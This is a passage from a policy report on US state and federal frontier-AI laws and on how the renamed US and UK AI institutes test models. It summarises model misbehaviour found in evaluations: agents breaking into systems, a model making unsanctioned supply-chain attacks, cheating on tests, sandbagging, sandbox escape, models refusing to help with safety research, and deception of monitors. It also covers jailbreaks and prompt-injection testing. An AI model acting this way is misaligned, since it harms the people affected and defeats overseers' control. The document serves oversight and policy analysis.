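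California's law also covers models that developers use internally, which the review under Trump's order may miss. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The office, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, keeps the summaries confidential.

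Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
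2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind requires no injury, so it covers near misses that fall outside the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because a company that had to report every such result might run fewer tests.

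The first and third kinds are too narrow. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would not have to report it under either heading unless somebody was hurt. The EU's Code gives a signatory five days to report the same event. AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, with no reported deaths or injuries. A California developer would probably have had to report such a break-in only if its model had also deceived the people monitoring it.

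California also protects some employees who report risks or violations, in provisions that Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) treats as a separate part of the law. They cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions don't protect an engineer on another team who notices a danger, although California's general whistleblower law may.

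Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, including a missing report, a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine alone won't persuade a leading developer to delay a profitable model, though a public finding that it had lied about safety might.

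### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

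New York's amended RAISE Act is close to California's law. Both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

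The more important difference is who enforces the law. New York has created an office with authority to write rules inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California's emergency office collects reports but has no comparable supervisory role.

Both laws combine elements of the two framings.

| | California and New York | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Any large group of people, or property worth more than $1 billion | National security |
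| What do testers examine? | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Mostly national security |
| Who enforces? | Civil authorities | Consumer protection |
| Who is told? | The public, through frameworks and release reports; the state alone, about incidents and internal use in California | Mostly consumer protection |

The ban on false statements resembles the deception rule in Section 5 of the FTC Act, but a developer can't avoid it by staying silent, because these states require developers to make statements about catastrophic risk and hold them to those statements.

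### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have tried to turn this model into national law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The draft would require large developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before they release new models and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but CAISI's standards would be voluntary.

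The draft also provides for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check a developer's work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, so the draft's sponsors at least recognised that someone has to decide how much protection is enough.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under either version, the developer would do most of the testing and someone else would check it.

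*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper of November 2026, would give the government much more of the work. It follows how the United States handles nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires.

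Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with full access to models and facilities. They would test whether the safeguards matched the hazard, and would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper also proposes independent testing of AI before high-risk military and intelligence use, and civil liability for defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks.

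A public hazard scale would fill the largest gap in the state laws, because companies would no longer choose their own thresholds. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect, since a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling before it picks a biosafety level. Examiners would have to test a model to discover its level, and tests set only a lower bound on that level. Levels for loss of control would be the hardest to write, because they would depend partly on how a model tends to behave.

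On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement;
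- pacing of the most advanced development.

Under the fourth element, a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it judged too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Unlike the other proposals, his outline regulates how companies use models to develop AI, which may happen long before there is a product to test.

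The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, has focused on the government's own ability to test. It proposed an enlarged centre called CAISI+, with secure computing facilities and specialist staff, which would evaluate models for catastrophic risks and give the president emergency assessments. It estimated running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year, a range that includes the $100 million in the House draft. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

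| Proposal | What it would test | Who would do the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Risks covered by each developer's plan | Developers, with outside verification |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risks, on a continuing basis | Developers, with independent auditors |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Whether safeguards match a public hazard level | Federal examiners inside companies |
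| Amodei's outline | Risks of new models, and of using them to build successors | Developers, auditors and embedded evaluators |
| CAISI+ | Capabilities that could lead to catastrophe | The government |

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills. That may change after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly.

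Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now the compact would add a political commitment but no new power to test AI systems.

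### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, who had led the campaign against Trump's May draft, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, soon after SB 53 became law, and blamed the company for a rush of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups.

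Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation than Sacks does, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone could preserve its lead, but one that applied only to the strongest models would give competitors time to catch up.

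However, the charge is weak as a criticism of the state laws. Capture of the kind Sacks describes works by imposing costs that only large companies can afford, but a start-up with revenue under $500 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of internal risk. It has to provide only a short transparency report and incident reports, and only if it trains a model above the computing threshold, which very few start-ups could afford to do.

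There is better evidence for a different kind of capture, in which a company helps write a weak law that keeps out a stronger one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

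This is a good reason not to let any developer write the thresholds, but it doesn't refute the case for having them. The September letter to Senate leaders asks that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and the unsigned framework would have the government do so.

### Federal pre-emption

The House draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would probably suspend much of SB 53 and of the RAISE Act, which will have been in force only briefly. Trump had already told federal agencies in Executive Order 14365 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't override a state statute the way an act of Congress can.

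Supporters of pre-emption want one set of rules. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. He was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who had just published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms. It would also be odd for the safety of a model used in every state to depend on laws passed in only two or three.

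The patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for catastrophic risk than for chatbots. New York amended its law to largely match California's SB 53, so a developer can write one framework for both. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept reports made under an equivalent federal law. The remaining differences, such as whether a developer has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, are a small burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. That burden could grow if other states pass laws that diverge from these two. Illinois legislators had passed a frontier-safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

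Opponents disagree about whether any federal law would justify blocking state rules. Anthropic told Congress in June not to block them unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The September coalition wants states to keep the right to go further even if Congress passes such a law. Anthropic's June position seems more reasonable for this narrow subject, provided the federal law includes testing that the states don't require. Replacing two state disclosure laws with a federal one that relies on voluntary standards would gain little, and the states couldn't improve on it for three years.

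### Disclosure without required tests

The most serious objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that they require companies to disclose their tests but don't prescribe any. A company's framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but it need not include a particular propensity evaluation, a minimum number of days for testers or an outside evaluator with real access. The EU's voluntary Code is much more specific on all three.

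A developer can therefore comply by writing a thin framework and following it, while a developer that promises more takes on legal risk with each added promise. Compliance is also difficult to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

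Defenders can reply that a legislature shouldn't write tests into a statute when the methods change every few months. Publication also lets researchers compare companies, and a developer whose framework omits loss of control will have to explain why. These benefits are real, but readers can judge only what a company chose to measure. In California, the summaries about internal use go to the state and aren't published, even though a model that evades oversight could do harm during internal use, before any release.

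Legislators could leave the details to an agency, as they do for banks and aircraft. In September 2026, senators were considering a duty of care that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would take the idea of reasonable care from injury law and apply it before anyone is injured. A company would have to defend its choice of tests to an official who could ask for more evidence, and showing that it had followed its own framework would no longer be enough.

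## Whether a change of framing changed what the US and UK institutes test

People who argue about framing assume that a government with a different purpose will run different tests. Britain and the United States provide a rough check. Each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 and removed "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, Britain in February and the United States in June. If framing determines testing, each institute's work should have changed after the renaming.

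Both institutes changed what they test, but in different ways. The American centre now publishes mostly assessments of Chinese models, with a heavy emphasis on hacking. The British institute stopped working on bias, took on more work about crime, and expanded its research on loss of control, which one might have expected a security framing to push out.

### The American mission before and after June 2025

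The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute under Biden's Executive Order 14110. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the institute's original mission as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) emphasises that the institute was to work with academics and civil society as well as companies. Its consortium had more than 280 organisations.

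Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained when he announced the new name on 3 June 2025 that officials had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". But the mission he gave the centre is mainly about national security. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten the country, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

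CAISI also has two tasks that have little to do with the safety of American models. It assesses adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and it represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The mission statement barely changed when the centre changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, in autumn 2026. It now has "SI", for superintelligence, where it had "AI", and it gives the same three examples of demonstrable risks. Loss of control is still not one of them. By then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests, so it is hard to argue that the risk was not demonstrable. The words "such as" would let officials test for it anyway, but the statement does not require it.

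CAISI's mission includes an instruction to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which is the closest it comes to addressing AI systems with hidden aims. That instruction applies only to adversaries' systems, so the mission explicitly covers a Chinese model that deceives its users, but CAISI has to read its remit broadly to cover an American model that does the same.

### Security testing under the old name

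The institute's testing already focused more on national security than on consumer protection before June 2025. Its two best-known evaluations, carried out with its British counterpart in late 2024, covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. In November 2024, while Biden was still president and the institute still had "safety" in its name, it also set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The taskforce brought in the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments to test models for dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

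Oduro, who works at the research institute Data & Society and strongly opposes the renaming, says the narrowing began in the US institute's first weeks. At a workshop in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked them to consider bias and discrimination in every group, because those problems also arise in evaluation and red-teaming. They did not, and the proposed group became one on safety and security. She says getting the government to take bias seriously was an "uphill battle" even under Biden.

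The US institute started with a broad mission but a fairly narrow set of tests, so anyone who compares only its two mission statements will overestimate how much its testing changed.

### What CAISI has published

The table lists the main model evaluations that the American institute has published under its various names.

| Date | Model | Tested before or after release | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
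| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | Before | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (with UK AISI) | Before | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 | After | General ability, hacking, security of agents, safeguards, political slant |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | After | General ability in five areas |
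| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | After | Maths, science, software, hacking, security of agents, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | After | Hacking, and whether safeguards stopped it |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | After | Hacking |

The dangers in the last column changed less than the nationality of the models. The institute tested both 2024 models, which were American, before their public release. All the later models are Chinese and were already available when CAISI published its results.

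The first evaluation of a Chinese model was also the broadest in subject. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The test of narratives is a propensity evaluation of whether a chatbot gives its users slanted answers. The FTC treats a similar worry about American chatbots as consumer protection.

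For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. To make such comparisons it uses the ability curve from psychological testing to put results from several benchmarks on one scale. If one model scores D points more than another, its odds of solving a given task are higher by a factor of

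10^(D/400).

If a model has an even chance at some task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. V4 Pro was about 200 points above an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, so its odds on a given task were roughly 3.2 times as high. CAISI then looks for the American model with a similar score and counts the months between the two release dates.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a full evaluation covers. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

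The evaluators then tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an office assistant. They hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether it would do an attacker's task instead of the user's. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. In tests of its safeguards, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when the evaluators simply told it to build attacks on 10 ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

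CAISI tests whether AI agents can be hijacked because a hijacked agent can give an attacker access to a government or company network. The same tests also help protect consumers, such as a person whose inbox the agent reads, so a consumer agency could have ordered them too.

Other parts of the assessment serve neither purpose. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 three sets of maths competition problems, and the report includes Z.ai's 2025 revenue ($105 million) and stock-market value ($65 billion). These results and figures help the centre assess the state of international competition, which is part of its mission, but they don't help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. Their inclusion is the clearest sign in the published work that the 2025 text affected what the centre measures.

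### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Kimi K3 evaluation was much narrower. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their results a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of hacking tests.

They used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

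| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws exploited to take full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success doesn't mean the model could break into a well-guarded company. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of its attempts.

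CAISI evaluated GLM-5.3 next, on 17 September, and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what CAISI found in the previous version.

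CAISI's recent reports include American models only for comparison. The evaluators tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. CAISI therefore still has privileged access to American models, but it seems to have stopped publishing reports about them.

### The agreements with American developers

The centre signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It now has agreements with five developers, including nearly every leading American company.

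The companies have disclosed a few details of this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI and UK AISI helped the two developers find security problems in their systems. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI wrote that the institutes had studied ChatGPT's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and "other national security relevant domains", and had attacked the company's AI agents to look for weaknesses.

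Microsoft signed agreements with the US and UK governments at about the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes both partnerships as covering the science of evaluation and security-focused tests of what models can do. UK AISI lists the subjects of the British partnership as high-risk capabilities, safeguards and "societal resilience", meaning how well people and institutions cope once AI is in wide use. Microsoft was evidently willing to work on a broader subject when the government asked for it.

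### American work that isn't about attackers

Some of CAISI's output fits poorly with a narrow idea of security. Its research blog has a study of cheating on agent evaluations, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as the testers meant it. NIST also lists:

- draft guidance on measuring uplift, or how much more people can do with AI than without it, open for comment until 22 February 2027;
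- key practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI;
- a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release;
- advice on the statistics of evaluations;
- help for the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, in evaluating AI before purchase.

The incident guidance is most relevant to loss of control, because an incident during training or evaluation is likely to come from the model's behaviour or its developer's mistakes. CAISI took up the subject even though its mission doesn't mention it.

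Guidance is different from testing, though. Developers can ignore the document, and CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of whether any American model tends to act against its developer's intentions.

The centre's international role has also shrunk somewhat. In July 2025, a month after the renaming, nine members of an international network of institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission among them, but not the United States. This one absence may mean only that the centre's staff were busy. The United States was still a member a year later, and by then the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, as UK AISI notes.

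### What Britain dropped and kept

The British government announced on 14 February 2025 that its renamed AI Security Institute would concentrate on crime and risks to national security. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks posed by the technology" (quoted in Oduro).

Four months earlier, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had listed four testing priorities: misuse, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and safeguards. The society team looked at whether models could manipulate people's beliefs and whether their advice was safe. The document doesn't mention bias, though the work on society could have included it. It says the team had begun to consider criminal misuse, so part of what ministers presented as a new direction was under way before they announced it.

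| Subject | October 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | An addition to the work on society | Tests of help with fraud and cybercrime; work on AI-generated child abuse images |
| Bias | Not named as a priority | Ruled out as a focus |
| Influence on users | Manipulation, safety of advice | Persuasion, flattery, false claims to be human |
| Loss of control | Agents that might limit human oversight | Self-replication, hidden abilities, sabotage, cheating, escape from test environments |

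The crime work produced an evaluation method for three complicated kinds of fraud and cybercrime. A security agency is therefore testing for harm that usually falls on ordinary consumers, and most of the victims are the kind of people the FTC tries to protect.

Research on how chatbots influence people also continued. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a study of persuasion with more than 76,000 participants that the institute published in *Science*. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, praises its "clearer, more focused remit", but its researchers have since studied how the phrasing of a question affects how much a model flatters the user, and whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked. Neither topic has much to do with foreign adversaries, and flattery is the alignment failure at the centre of the American lawsuits over GPT-4o.

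### Loss of control at the renamed British institute

Work on loss of control and alignment grew the most. Within a month of the renaming, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. It then built a benchmark called RepliBench for early signs that a model can copy itself, and tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. In November 2025 it reported on tests for misalignment in three Claude models, one of them not yet released.

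The UK institute also funded research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, a grant programme it runs with outside partners. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had funded 60 projects. The £27 million is more than three times CAISI's total annual funding.

One British study of sabotage unexpectedly found that two of the four models often refused outright to help with safety research, according to a summary by the website Nexairi. Their stated reasons included concern about the research's direction and about their own part in training other systems. Someone designing a test only to measure help with weapons or hacking would have had no reason to check for such refusals.

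In September 2026 UK AISI published a propensity evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, an American model. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That July, agents in one of the institute's own tests had carried out such an attack on a real software project. Eleven days before the Astra results, CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Both institutes were working under a security framing and were concerned with hacking, but CAISI measured what GLM-5.3 could do for an attacker, while UK AISI measured what Astra did when nobody had asked it to attack.

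The overlap between hacking and loss of control helps explain why loss-of-control testing survived in Britain. In March 2026 the institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of the sealed computer environment it runs in. Breaking out takes the same skill whether a criminal tells the agent to do it, which is a cyberattack, or the agent does it on its own initiative, which is a loss of control. A security agency that pays to test for one therefore gets part of the test for the other.

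Cheating is a similar case. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Even a tester who cares only about hackers has to catch this, because cheating makes the score wrong. CAISI came to the subject in the same way. But a tester with that motive needs only to correct the score, while someone worried about alignment wants to know why the model cheated and whether it would do so elsewhere.

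### Critics of the two renamings

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on AI and society, said he was deeply concerned that bias was no longer in the British institute's scope. Oduro makes a similar complaint about both countries. She argues that governments now study harms that threaten the nation state and neglect discrimination, even though it is among the best documented harms of AI.

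Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, made a different criticism, which concerned the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would examine the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but feared that piecemeal tests would give military systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted evaluators who were insulated from partnerships with industry.

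Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same and that the new focus would protect people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life.

On loss of control, the record since then supports Kyle, and if anything he understated his case. On bias, his answer holds only if the institute had been doing little work on it, since otherwise excluding it would have changed what the institute did. The October 2024 list suggests that it had been doing little, so the effect on its tests was probably small. Birtwistle and Oduro can still say that bias deserved more attention before and now has almost no chance of getting it at the institute.

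Khlaaf's point about industry is harder to dismiss. The British institute cannot require companies to provide their models, and it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. It has still published unflattering results about some of these companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra. There is less to say about her worry over defence because the institute does not appear to have published any evaluation of a military system.

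### Could something other than framing explain the changes?

Four other things changed or differed at the same time, and each could account for part of the record.

The growing emphasis on hacking may be a response to what models can do. UK AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Chinese open-weight models also got closer to the frontier. UK AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind on hacking in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 even though ministers never told it to assess adversaries. The US institute would probably have tested them too under its old mission.

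CAISI can test an open-weight model without permission. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers. A report on an unreleased American model requires the cooperation of the developer, who may want to keep the results private. This difference is a good explanation for the many reports on Chinese models but a poor one for the small number on American models, because the institute produced two of those in 2024 with agreements covering only two companies. It now has five such agreements.

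CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A small budget favours tests that a computer can run and mark. UK AISI's 2024 account of its methods says that automated tests take a few days to run, while expert red-teaming and studies with human subjects can take several weeks. Hacking challenges are particularly easy to mark automatically, because the model passes only if it finds a hidden piece of text. Research on how a model behaves when it appears to be unmonitored is slower, and people have to read long records of the model's actions.

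Funding therefore explains much of the difference between the two countries, but much less of the change within the United States, because in 2024, too, Congress gave the institute no more than about $10 million.

The American centre lost staff in 2025 and after. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The British institute, by contrast, already had an alignment researcher, Geoffrey Irving, as chief scientist in 2024, and was planning work on loss of control that August. People hired under the old name kept working on the problems they had been hired for.

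Staffing depends partly on framing. A researcher who wants to study deception in AI systems has less reason to join, or stay in, an office whose mission leaves the subject out. Some of the effect of a new framing may therefore come through resignations and job applications over several years, and someone comparing test reports would attribute that part to staffing.

### How much the two countries can tell us

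The British case shows that an institute can test AI for national security and still work on alignment. The UK institute has "security" in its name and remit and a partnership with the defence ministry, yet it has published more on sabotage, cheating and deception than it did before the change of framing.

How a remit describes the risks to be studied may matter more than whether it uses the word "security". British ministers asked for work on the "most serious" risks, and loss of control qualifies because the possible harm is so large, even if the evidence is thin. The American text specifies "demonstrable" risks, so anyone who wants to study a danger must first show that it exists. This is nearly circular for a danger that models may conceal, because demonstrating it would require testing.

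The evidence that framing changed testing is strongest where the new text contained a specific instruction. CAISI was told to compare American and adversary systems, and it now publishes such comparisons, which include maths scores and a company's market value. Britain said its institute would not focus on bias, and bias does not appear in the titles of the institute's later work. Where the new texts contained no instruction, as with loss of control, the two institutes took different approaches, but money and staff are at least as likely as framing to be the reason.

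None of this measures how much the change of framing affected testing. Both governments changed their framing within four months of each other, so neither can serve as a control for the other. Two countries are also too few to separate the effect of framing from the effect of one institute having eight times the other's budget.

The published record may also be misleading. CAISI has stopped releasing some of its research, and it could be testing American models for deception without telling anyone. If so, the US would have changed what it discloses more than what it tests, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. A fairer comparison would include a government that kept the older framing. Australia's institute is called the AI Safety Institute, and it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with the British one. Its first few years of tests would show what an institute examines when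 nobody has told it to concentrate on security.

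## Whether secret and discretionary review can be relied on

In 2026 the US government began intervening in the release of particular AI models, and it published almost nothing about how it had judged them. Supporters say that secrecy keeps useful information from attackers and that discretion lets officials act within days. Critics reply that nobody outside the government can tell whether a model was tested or, if it was, whether it failed.

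### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, a letter to Anthropic from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

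According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account of the government's side, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and turned to export controls as a last resort after it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws already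 known.

Anthropic then ran the comparison itself, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers.

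Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, and its own earlier caution partly supports the government's case. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that the company had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way around those safeguards would be a foreseeable risk to national security. The seriousness of that risk depends on what the jailbreak unlocks, which could range from one borderline task to every kind of cyberattack. The government has published neither the Amazon report nor any test of its own.

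On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, the company under review, is the only public source for this finding, which is the closest thing to an official test result in the case.

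### Was it an export?

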